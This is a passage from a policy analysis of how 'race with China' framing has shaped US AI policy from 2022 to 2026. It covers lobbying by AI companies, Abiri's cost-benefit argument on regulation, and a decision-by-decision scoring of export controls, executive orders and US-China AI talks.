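These differences are real and concern people misusing a model, but they turn safety into another asymmetry, one that favors the United States. Dangers that depend on which country is more careful support the case for an American lead much more than dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent do, because the leading country would face those first.

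Anthropic wants safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they would go best if the United States had a large advantage. It wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, well above any current estimate of the US lead. The Cold War offers little support for the idea that a large lead helps talks, since Washington accepted limits on missile defenses only after it had lost most of its lead over Moscow. A large lead could let Washington offer and threaten more, but it would also give Beijing a reason to wait until it had caught up.

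Four months later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so ignorance or indifference is unlikely to explain the omission in May. Critics explain it by saying that a paper organized around two competing countries has no natural place for a danger that isn't specific to either. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic was writing about chip controls and kept to the subject. Events over the summer may also have changed the company's priorities. The May paper doesn't show which explanation is right. Whatever the reason, a legislator who read only that paper would not have learned about the danger Anthropic fears.

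Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won. By that test, its paper uses competitive-strategy framing but not race framing. But the paper also calls 2026 the likely "breakaway opportunity" for American AI and says the window will not stay open long, which has much the same effect on a reader deciding whether a delay is acceptable. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* first challenges the assumption that the window is short. It points out that Amodei's January 2025 version of the argument expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and asks why the date has moved to 2028. A shift of a year or two is within the normal error of such forecasts, and AI has advanced quickly since. The stronger objection is that if the window keeps moving, the current year will always look decisive.

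### Writers who combine rivalry with shared danger

Documents that prioritize rivalry with China can also discuss catastrophe. CNAS (2025), announcing Bill Drexel's report *Promethean Rivalry*, listed catastrophic risks as one of four areas in which competition with China would have "world-altering" effects. Beall (2025) told a House committee in June that the United States could face an existential crisis if any nation developed superintelligence under present conditions, "particularly a hostile nation". He then proposed a strategy to protect, promote and prepare. His first pillar was to stop Chinese military researchers from buying or stealing American technology, and his second was to promote that technology.

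Beall's testimony warns of a danger that any country could cause, then proposes a remedy aimed at China. Critics would say this turns a shared risk into a reason to compete. A strategist could answer that Congress can act this year to restrict what China buys, while nobody has a tested way to control a superintelligence.

Writing about national security can also start with the danger. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group with roots in the Manhattan Project, held a forum in the Capitol with the Future of Life Institute in September 2025. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) lists the risks the forum covered, which were misuse, proliferation and loss of control. It also lists questions about which warning signs to watch for and what Washington could do now without regretting it later. The forum addressed many of the same lawmakers as the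 other documents. A focus on national security therefore doesn't exclude loss of control, and much depends on whether the writer starts from the danger or from the rival.

These four documents are a weak test. They were chosen for their prominence and cannot represent the thousands that officials see, and none of their writers was assigned a frame at random. People's existing worries may lead them to write comparisons with China or to organize forums on losing control of AI. A better study would compare what each kind of document leaves out when the same organization writes both, as Anthropic does.

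### Counting the race frame

In *Mainframes* (2020), researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 4,000 English-language articles about AI from a seven-year period. The number that presented AI as a competition grew, but their share of all AI articles fell because total coverage grew faster.

CSET's follow-up, *Contending Frames* (2021), compared competition with three other framings of AI: killer robots, an economic gold rush and a world without work. Both studies are evidence against the idea that rivalry had taken over the whole discussion of AI. But they cover public writing rather than the documents officials use, and they predate ChatGPT, the 2022 export controls and most of the lobbying that critics now complain about.

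*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, examines that lobbying. It traces the story of a race with China from 2017 to 2025, including who told it and which policies they wanted. Lu set out much of the argument in *Transformer*.

Defense contractors as well as AI companies have presented AI as a contest with China from early on. After China published its national AI plan in 2017, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS ran a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the technological contest to the space race. Palantir and Scale AI later urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and Scale's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won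 large contracts. This is consistent with critics' claim that lobbying drove the spending, but the Pentagon would also have asked for more money if it had its own reasons to worry about China.

In the earliest example from OpenAI, The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman, who now runs the company, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One of the officials concluded that this "was just being used as a sales pitch".

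### OpenAI's submission of 2025

In March 2025 OpenAI responded to the White House's request for advice on its AI Action Plan with a submission that mentions China more than 30 times. The publication Transformer found that every policy proposal in the submission mentioned China. OpenAI cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centers faster, increase government agencies' use of AI and loosen copyright limits on training data. Each of these policies would help OpenAI even if China had no AI companies.

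Copyright is an example of this argument. Companies and writers disagree about whether a company may train a model on novels and newspapers without paying for them, and American courts have ways to decide that. Once the company says that Chinese competitors will train on the same works regardless, the writers seem to be asking the country to lose. The company may well be right about Chinese competitors, but that doesn't determine whether the writers should be paid, since the government could let companies train on the works and require them to pay.

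Many other submissions made arguments similar to OpenAI's. Google's described a global competition in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome". Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, reviewed the submissions and found shared themes, including energy and infrastructure, federal rules that would override state AI laws, and export controls to keep the United States ahead of rivals such as China. A paper by the consultancy American Global Strategies (2026), published the week of the Beijing summit, makes the broadest version of the argument. It calls AI a lever of power that could eclipse nuclear weapons, and recommends low regulation and competitive tax policies, both of which businesses sought long before AI.

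Evidence that such appeals change decisions has to come from cases where somebody used the argument and officials then chose.

### Two bills

A website opposing California's SB 1047 warned about China and asked residents to contact their state assembly members. The assembly passed the bill anyway, as did the state senate, so the warning failed with the legislators it was aimed at. It could still have influenced the governor, who vetoed the bill but gave other reasons.

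The second was a ten-year ban on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025. Its supporters warned that without it, the country would lose an AI arms race to China. The House passed a bill containing the ban in May, but Congress never enacted the ban.

| Decision-maker | What opponents of regulation wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California legislature, 2024 | Reject SB 1047 | Passed it |
| California's governor, 2024 | Veto SB 1047 | Vetoed it |
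| US House, 2025 | Ban state AI laws for ten years | Passed the ban |
| Congress as a whole, 2025 | Enact the ban | Did not enact it |

The side that cited China got its way in two of the four decisions. Each decision also involved other arguments, so the outcomes don't show whether citing China persuaded anyone. But if citing China reliably settled the debate, as some in Washington believe, that side should have won more often.

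Funding for the argument has grown since. Meta funded the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements about protecting America's competitive edge. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the political fund Leading the Future, which raised over $100 million. Among other things, it opposes policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

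### What giving up regulation would have to buy

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri examines what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. He asks whether this belief is right if national security is the goal. He doesn't dispute that AI matters for security or ask whether "arms race" is a good metaphor.

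His argument can be put as an inequality. Suppose a rule delays the leading country by $m$ months, each month of lead is worth $v$ to its security, and the rule lowers the probability of a disaster costing $H$ by $\Delta p$. The rule is worth having when

$$\Delta p \times H > v \times m$$

Let a month of lead be the unit, so $v=1$, and suppose that a disaster would be as bad as losing 500 months of lead. A rule that shortens the lead by a month is worth having if it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. For a reporting rule that takes about six days, the threshold is only 0.04 points, and for a year's delay it is 2.4 points. These figures are invented, but they show how much the word "any" strengthens the belief that Abiri describes. A government could reasonably reject the year's delay, but to reject all three rules it would have to think that months of lead are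 enormously valuable or that oversight achieves almost nothing.

Abiri attacks three assumptions, which correspond to parts of the inequality:

- **Leads last.** If a lead disappears quickly, a month of it is worth less, so $v$ is small. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months.
- **Rules are slow.** If regulation costs little time, $m$ is small. Abiri argues that clear rules can even speed companies up by reducing uncertainty about what they may be sued for.
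- **Speed makes a country safer.** Abiri argues that it doesn't, because deregulation leaves $\Delta p \times H$ unclaimed in three forms: cyberattacks and mass disinformation soon, biological weapons later, and eventually AGI that nobody can control.

The first argument is weaker than it looks, because a gap in test scores doesn't measure a lead in months, and a lead that is easy to lose could also be a reason to protect it more fiercely. Abiri's case would be stronger if it relied on drafting, which reduces how much of the lead is lost in a delay.

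Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on the cost of rules concerns environmental regulation. One review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. But car makers and power companies had years to adapt, while AI companies release new models every few months, so the same delay could matter more for them. His claim that environmental standards "created" Tesla and BYD is too strong, because many other things contributed.

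The last argument is the strongest because it doesn't depend on what China does. A country that releases a model without testing it for dangerous biological knowledge faces the resulting risk whether or not it is ahead. Defenders of speed would have to show that being first reduces that risk, and most of their documents offer no argument that it does.

Abiri concludes that the belief survives because it serves companies that dislike oversight and politicians who like simple stories, rather than because it improves security. The evidence that it serves these groups is good, but ruling out security as a reason goes too far, since some people hold the belief sincerely and careful people still disagree about his arguments on $v$ and $m$.

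### One argument, opposite policies

If people used the China argument mainly to justify what they already wanted, it should appear on both sides of the same question, and each side's position should match its interests. The debate over chip exports fits this pattern well. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese models that copy its own, cites the rivalry with China to argue for tighter export controls. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. An industry association that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed tighter controls.

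Officials have also used the argument both for and against restricting chip sales to China. In Biden's White House, some senior officials thought AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and would give its first owner lasting dominance, so they wanted to keep chips from China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser under Trump, has dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction. If he is right, the case for withholding chips is weaker, because there is no imminent breakthrough to keep China from reaching first. The Trump administration changed the policy but kept talking about a race, and redefined winning as having the world run on American technology.

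The language of competition may still have had an effect. Officials who disagree about whether to sell chips agree that the aim is to stay ahead of China, and this shared aim may keep them from considering other options, such as a limit that applies to both countries. A study that compares only the two sides of the chip debate would miss this effect.

People worried about AI safety have also found the rivalry useful. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in The Cairo Review, the idea of controlling AI through computing power came partly from researchers who wanted to prevent misuse by anyone. An early source was a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others. Avin later helped design *Intelligence Rising*, and Clark co-founded Anthropic. In 2021 and 2022 the concern narrowed to China, and the chip controls followed. On this account, a policy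 first meant as a general safeguard became politically possible when its supporters aimed it at a rival. So rivalry can also win support for restrictions, at least when they apply to the other country.

The chip controls are also the best evidence that an assessment affected a decision. The 2021 commission asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, and the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls in October 2022. Jason Matheny, who had served on the commission, went to work on technology policy at the White House. He had earlier researched risks to human survival at Oxford, so his career also shows how much the two concerns overlap. The commission may have influenced policy more through the people it brought together than through its report. People with Matheny's views might have recommended the same controls without the commission.

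Not everyone who makes this argument is clearly doing so because it is convenient. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published his case for beating China in AI, and shortly afterwards he started a fund that invests in energy, chips and data centers and is now reportedly worth over $1.5 billion. He profits if governments follow his advice, but someone who sincerely believed his forecast would also invest in it. Motive matters less to the question of racing, because even an insincere argument can lead an official to relax a safety rule.

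### Who pays the writers

The 2021 commission drew heavily on companies that stood to gain from its recommendations. ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* noted that the commissioners serving under Schmidt included people from Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, but nobody from a privacy or civil rights group. These companies sell computing services, which some of the billions in recommended spending would buy. The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) also came from a commission with industry members, including people from Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and Anthropic. Nvidia and Anthropic disagree about selling chips to China, but they can both support American leadership.

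The critics also have ties, but to different institutions. The Federation of American Scientists worked with the Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence banned. Abiri teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law and is affiliated with Yale and Singapore Management University. American and Chinese hawks will each notice his tie to the other country, but neither tie shows whether his arguments are sound. Shakeel Hashim, who co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, edits Transformer, which published Lu's account of their paper.

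Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds work on both sides of this debate. It draws on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and focuses on global catastrophic risks. It funded CSET and RAND, which Transformer lists among the organizations that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China. Perry World House lists Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn as other funders of RAND's work on AGI. CNAS (2025) thanks Founders Pledge for supporting a different report on AI and says CNAS keeps sole control over what it publishes. Open Philanthropy has close links with Anthropic and once gave OpenAI $30 million. It is also the main funder of Transformer, which discloses this in its article criticizing the race story. Dismissing every document the foundation funded would exclude some of the most influential American work on competing with China and one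 of the most detailed critiques of that work.

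## American decisions on AI since 2022

Only the decisions officials make can show whether arguments from commissions and lobbyists persuaded them. The US government has made about ten notable decisions on AI and China since 2022. For each one, it helps to know which comparison of the two countries officials had, what reasons they gave, what they did, and whether something other than fear of China also explains it. Officials read classified assessments that may stay secret for decades, so the public record probably understates how much analysis mattered.

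### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. The department said Beijing used such technology to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses, but it did not mention a race to AGI.

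In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence assessed the American and Chinese chip industries and recommended that the United States stay at least two generations ahead of China. Three weeks before the controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough, and that in some technologies the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Officials could tell when they had met the commission's target, but Sullivan's aim sets no point at which the lead is large enough.

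Transformer, citing WIRED, attributes key work on the controls to Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, and to Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who both became White House technology advisers. The controls also built on earlier measures. The first Trump administration had already cut the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC off from much American technology, and Sullivan said the sanctions on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine had shown how powerful export controls could be.

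The controls don't count as racing in any of its three senses, because they did not speed up American development, loosen a safeguard or reject a mutual limit. The United States was trying to slow China by using an asymmetry, which is what a competitive strategist would recommend. The controls could still have caused racing if Beijing sped up in response, but the decision to race would have been China's.

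Biden's officials became more worried about AGI after ChatGPT came out. In January 2025, as the administration was leaving office, Axios reported that every background conversation with Biden's "high command" had come back to China, and that officials had calculated each move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". They said nothing else mattered. This is about as strong as race framing gets, and it came from people speaking privately about their own reasons. Yet in October 2023 the same administration had ordered companies training the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government, so intense worry about China did not rule out a new safeguard. Officials might have asked for more if they had worried less, but there is no public evidence that they considered doing so.

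### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chhabra, who had worked on the chip controls, helped to lead the American delegation. The controls had not prevented the meeting, but the Chinese delegation used it to complain about American restrictions, while the Americans raised China's misuse of AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no second session before Biden left office.

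In Peru on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limited both countries, but Washington gave up nothing by making it. American policy had required a human in such decisions since 2022 at the latest, and the promise gave neither side an advantage. The agreement is evidence that rivals can accept some shared limits, but it doesn't show whether Washington would accept one that narrowed its lead.

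### A Manhattan Project without a Congress to fund it

Three days later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report, whose leading recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This is the clearest case of a formal body recommending racing in the narrow sense of faster development.

The commission exists to study China, and its report covered Chinese technology and industry at length, but it contained very little evidence that Beijing had an AGI program for the United States to race against. It also had little on how far each country was from AGI, or on what China would do once it saw the American program. The recommendation looks more like a slogan than a conclusion drawn from the report's assessment.

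Congress never created the program. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to speed up science with AI, supercomputers and federal data. His order compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, but Genesis is meant to produce scientific discoveries rather than AGI. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission, joined the new administration as a senior State Department official, so the program's supporters had access to it.

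Private investment probably explains the outcome better than any fear of provoking Beijing. American companies were already planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers, and the government could speed up progress by helping them get land, permits and electricity. A legislator who accepted all the arguments about the race could therefore still have thought the program unnecessary.

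### The AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI oversight on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform six months earlier, where they complained about lost innovation and left-wing ideas rather than China. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the repeal. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because Biden's order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". R1 cannot have caused the repeal, and Sacks was using it to justify a choice his party had already made.

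The race was more central six months later, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which opened with the aim of global dominance. According to Transformer, its measures included removing regulatory barriers, speeding up data center construction, discouraging state AI laws and having the government, especially the Pentagon, buy AI faster.

The plan is a mixed example of racing. It clearly sought faster development, and it also sought lighter regulation, but it kept some work on safety, including federal testing of advanced models for national security risks and research on how to understand and control AI systems. Officials also justified some of this safety work by the rivalry, since they wanted the government to evaluate Chinese models.

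Officials asked companies and the public for advice before writing the plan, but the administration did not publish a net assessment with it. In March, Defense Secretary Hegseth had abolished the Pentagon office that specialized in such assessments. The plan did direct the Pentagon and intelligence agencies to keep comparing how widely the American and rival security establishments had adopted AI. That comparison is sensible, but the White House requested it after choosing dominance as its goal, so the results could affect only how the government pursued that goal.

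The administration would probably have wanted most of the plan even without the race. It also favored deregulation in industries where competition with China was not a concern. The goal of dominance may have had more effect on what the plan left out, such as any limit that would apply to both the United States and China.

### Selling chips to China again

The Trump administration loosened the chip controls in January 2026. The Commerce Department said it would review licenses for certain advanced chips case by case, subject to conditions, according to Global Times (2026), the Chinese state newspaper. The change mainly concerned Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. Trump had announced in December 2025 that the government would take 25% of the revenue from sales.

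Officials who believed that the first country to AGI wins everything would be unlikely to sell the other side better chips. The decision makes more sense if the race is for customers, since Sacks wanted Chinese companies to depend on American technology. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes his view that the Chinese are "probably many years behind". If he is right about the orders, the policy has not made China dependent on American technology or helped it very much.

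Nvidia's interest in selling chips, the government's share of the revenue and Trump's wish for better trade relations all explain the decision at least as well as a theory of the race does. No public assessment seems to have recommended the decision, which involved none of the three kinds of racing.

### A postponed order and two banned models

In May 2026 Trump postponed a nearly finished executive order on AI safety, and press reports said he cited the race with China. Of the American decisions since 2022, this one best fits the critics' claim that rivalry gives officials a license to accelerate. But a reported remark is weak evidence of his motive, especially since he had other objections to regulating AI.

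The order Trump signed the following month let companies decide whether the government would review their new models, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. That is a weaker safeguard than Biden's compulsory reporting, but slightly stronger than what existed in May, when there was no federal review order.

Also in June, the administration banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity guardrails. It had to use export control law because no American law deals specifically with AI safety. An official who believed that every month counted against China would have found the ban hard to justify. Later that month, the treasury secretary was calling a Chinese lead the country's greatest danger (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting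 ahead, Bessent says*).

Despite the race language, officials held back a leading American model when they were worried about that one in particular. The ban lasted only weeks, so it shows nothing about how the administration would treat a year-long slowdown.

### The answer to the slowdown calls of September 2026

On 8 September, before anyone in the industry had called for a slowdown, Bessent said at an event hosted by the news site Breitbart that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". He added that there would be "no day after tomorrow", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). Biden's departing officials had told Axios nearly the same thing twenty months earlier, although the two administrations disagreed about chips and safety rules.

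Four days after Bessent spoke, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported him. Trump answered from Ireland the next day. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, adding that the United States was leading and he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson said much the same on CNN: "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (TheWrap, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). Johnson also did not expect Congress to lead on AI safety (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*).

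Trump gave several other reasons. He told an audience in Los Angeles by phone that the warnings were a hoax and that robots would not take over the world. He wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong, smart president, and he wondered why any industry would ask for rules that could bankrupt it. China may have influenced Trump's answer, but his other reasons would have been enough, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has no reason to slow down even without competition from China.

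Johnson said that if the companies wanted to slow down, "that's fine", and objected only to Congress making them. Sacks similarly wrote that he supported any company that held back a frightening model and that it needed nobody's permission. In October Bessent told Axios that executives calling for a slowdown should slow down themselves. The Egyptian news site elbalad.news summarizes the interview in *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة*.

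If a slowdown by American companies would let China overtake the United States, it would do so whether the slowdown was voluntary or required by law. All three men used the argument about China against compulsory limits but not against voluntary ones. They could answer that companies can speed up again within days if a Chinese rival gets close, while a law takes months to repeal. That is a fair objection, but a legal limit that lapsed if the American lead shrank would have met it, and none of them asked for one. The simplest reading is that they disliked regulation and that China was their most respectable reason for opposing it.

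Bessent's testimony to the House Financial Services Committee also fits this reading. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he warned that the large laboratories might capture their regulators, wanted more open models, and complained that Chinese companies copy American models. A government that cared only about its lead would hesitate to encourage models that Chinese companies can take, so Bessent evidently also cared about competition among American companies.

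A moratorium in September was very unlikely even without any talk of China. Congress was divided over AI, and the House was about to leave Washington until after the November elections. Democrats promised to act, but Trump could veto whatever they passed.

No official cited an estimate of the lead with a figure in it. Trump said only that the United States was ahead.

### The White House accord

On the morning of 29 September, Johnson said he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary (Stan 2026, *'I hope it's voluntary'*). Hours later, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed an accord with six companies. According to the Associated Press, each company would set up internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for safety. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump rejected new federal rules and told reporters that the government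 would rely heavily on self-regulation while the Justice Department and the FBI enforced existing law.

The accord is a small step toward stronger safeguards from a president who had dismissed the danger two weeks earlier. The companies gave up almost no speed, because auditors can work while training continues. The administration accepted a milder version of the independent evaluators that Amodei wanted but ignored his proposal to limit the rate of progress, and the rivalry argument applies to that proposal. An official who accepted the race but wanted some protection could consistently sign the accord.

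Other pressures easily explain why officials signed. AI agents had attacked real companies over the summer, voters were turning against AI and data centers, and the elections were five weeks away. AI companies were also asking for outside scrutiny themselves. Nothing in the public account suggests officials signed because they had learned that the American lead was safe.

In early October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI work, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). His office produces the annual threat assessment, so its comparisons with China can now inform decisions more directly. Unlike Andrew Marshall, Clayton now oversees both the official judgment of Chinese AI and the American response to it.

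### The dialogue with Beijing

On 16 September, eight days after saying that nothing else would matter, Bessent said in a statement that the United States "remains the leader in AI" and was open to AI talks with China on "avoiding shared risks" (Curi and Caputo 2026, in *Scoop*). This is the closest any official came to the strategists' argument that a country confident of its lead can risk cooperating. Bessent mentioned the lead and the talks in the same sentence, but he did not say that the lead was why he was open to talks.

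Four days later he met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where they discussed a channel for raising concerns about AI, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). China's commerce ministry counts the first AI dialogue as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, which was probably this meeting. When Xi came to Washington that week, he and Trump agreed to set up the channel. The White House said they also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

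Bessent told Axios in October that the talks had covered AI agents that nobody controls and the use of AI by non-state groups for hacking or biological attacks. The two rivals were therefore discussing loss of control, a danger that critics think rivalry hides. In the same interview, he called warnings about human extinction exaggerated and said that the Chinese could not be allowed to overtake the United States. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) likewise reports that he criticized "alarmism" but wanted more cooperation with China.

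He set out the reasoning most fully in New York on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two governments to:

- exchange good practice in testing advanced models before their release;
- share ways of keeping human judgment in command of the technology;
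- alert each other directly to serious incidents.

He said the two nations could reconcile "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership", and warned against illusions about their differences. If both governments exchange testing methods, companies in both countries could find dangerous behavior sooner without having to slow down.

On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centers abroad. Until then, the companies had been able to rent chips there that they could not buy. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. At the time, the administration was dealing with a scandal at Nvidia over alleged Chinese espionage, during which Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. Nvidia said its board had no reason to think that secrets had been compromised, and Beijing called the allegations groundless. The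 scandal may have made it easier to issue a tougher rule, though American officials had been concerned about rented chips for much longer.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the new restrictions. Trump told NBC that they favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told other Asia-Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and that his government opposed and would not allow "any form of globalist regulation," according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

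The next day Bessent announced the most specific result, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed a human should be involved in any major military operation. He said this had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview called the American lead the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

The pledge is broader than the 2024 nuclear statement but much less precise. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, points out that a commander might approve a whole operation once or each strike separately, and that Washington has not said which would be enough. The Chinese account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how it would check the other, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The Straits Times' *Trump,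 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore an alert channel, but that its scope and operation were still unclear. By early December the dialogue had produced the pledge, the planned channel and an intention to compare testing methods. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

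A wish for better trade relations explains the dialogue at least as well as fear of a shared danger does. Bessent handles both trade and AI, and the AI talks took place alongside tariff talks. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) lists a longer tariff truce and Chinese purchases of American coal among the September results. After the Republicans' losses in November, Trump also wanted China to buy more from American farmers. A government seeking those things would benefit from a subject on which both presidents could agree.

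Bessent used some of the strongest race language of any official and then ran the talks himself, which is evidence against the critics' claim that rivalry makes cooperation look naive. But nothing on his list would affect the American lead. He deliberately treated the pledge as separate from competition, so the talks can't show what would happen if Beijing proposed that both countries slow down.

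### Scoring the decisions

The table records conduct under the three meanings of racing. The last column gives the best explanation other than fear of a Chinese lead.

| Decision | Faster development | Weaker safeguards | Refused mutual limit | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, 2022 | No | No | No | Military uses, earlier controls on Huawei |
| Geneva and nuclear statement, 2024 | No | No | No, accepted one | Already American policy |
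| Manhattan Project call, 2024 | Proposed, not adopted | No | No | Private spending made it unnecessary |
| Repeal of Biden's order, 2025 | Little | Yes | No | Party platform |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Yes | Partly | No | General deregulation |
| H200 sales, 2026 | No | No | No | Trade, revenue, Nvidia's sales |
| Postponed order and voluntary review, 2026 | Unclear | Yes, compared with Biden's rules | No | Dislike of regulation |
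| Answer to slowdown calls, September 2026 | Kept the pace | Declined new rules | None on offer | Disbelief in the danger |
| White House accord, 2026 | No | No, slightly stronger | No | Elections, summer attacks |
| Dialogue and military pledge, 2026 | No | No | No, accepted one in principle | Trade relations |

Among these decisions, weaker safeguards are more common than faster development, and refusals of a mutual limit are very rare. They are rare mainly because Beijing did not offer a slowdown either. The Chinese government had rejected the idea in September, so Washington never had to answer a real proposal. The closest case came earlier, in February 2025, when the United States declined to sign a declaration on AI that China signed at a summit in Paris. But the declaration was not binding, and Britain, which was not racing China, also declined. Trump's promise in Shenzhen to block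 "globalist" rules suggests he would reject a stricter text, though the reason he gave was the technology's potential rather than China's progress.

Each decision that weakened a safeguard came with talk of China, but each has another explanation that would probably have been enough. The talk of China may still have mattered, because an additional reason may lead an official to act sooner or go further. The postponed order of May 2026 is the case most worth investigating. Internal drafts and emails could show whether its supporters had won the argument before anyone mentioned China.

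### How often an assessment mattered

A formal assessment can be shown to have influenced only one of the ten decisions, the 2022 chip controls, and that influence came partly through the people who worked on the assessment. It pushed policy toward holding China back, and officials then replaced the commission's limited target with an unlimited one. The China commission also formally recommended a crash program, but Congress did not act on it. Short statements about winning or being overtaken were much more common. They accompanied the Action Plan, the postponed order and the September refusals, and none of them depended on the size of the lead.

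The strategists' argument depends on officials comparing the United States with China and concluding that they can safely slow down. No public decision since 2022 shows officials doing this. The closest case came in June 2026, when officials held back two Anthropic models, but they did so because of what the models might do, without reference to how far behind China was.

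## How China has responded to American race language

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that American talk of an AI race could be self-fulfilling. His warning has come true only if China has begun racing and American language is part of the reason. Researchers who study China disagree about whether it has begun racing, mostly because they trust different evidence.

### Plans for spreading AI through the economy

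Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told the House committee on China on 16 April that "the goal of Chinese policymakers is not to achieve AGI" (Chan 2026). He said they want a general-purpose technology that will speed up many industries and services. He described China as running several other races: to make models that need less computing power, to get people and firms to use them, and to put AI into physical machines. The Chinese company Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots last year, and AI for robots is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

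Spending figures support the same conclusion. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. But American chip controls and a shortage of capital hold Chinese companies back, so their smaller budgets may reflect these limits more than their ambitions.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the country's main AI plan, the AI+ initiative, in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption and public administration, and the publication Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The state planning agency has also compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. AI+ came out a month after the White House published an AI plan that opened by describing a race for global dominance. Chinese officials had probably drafted most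 of AI+ by then, so the lack of any reference to AGI is only weak evidence that American language had no effect.

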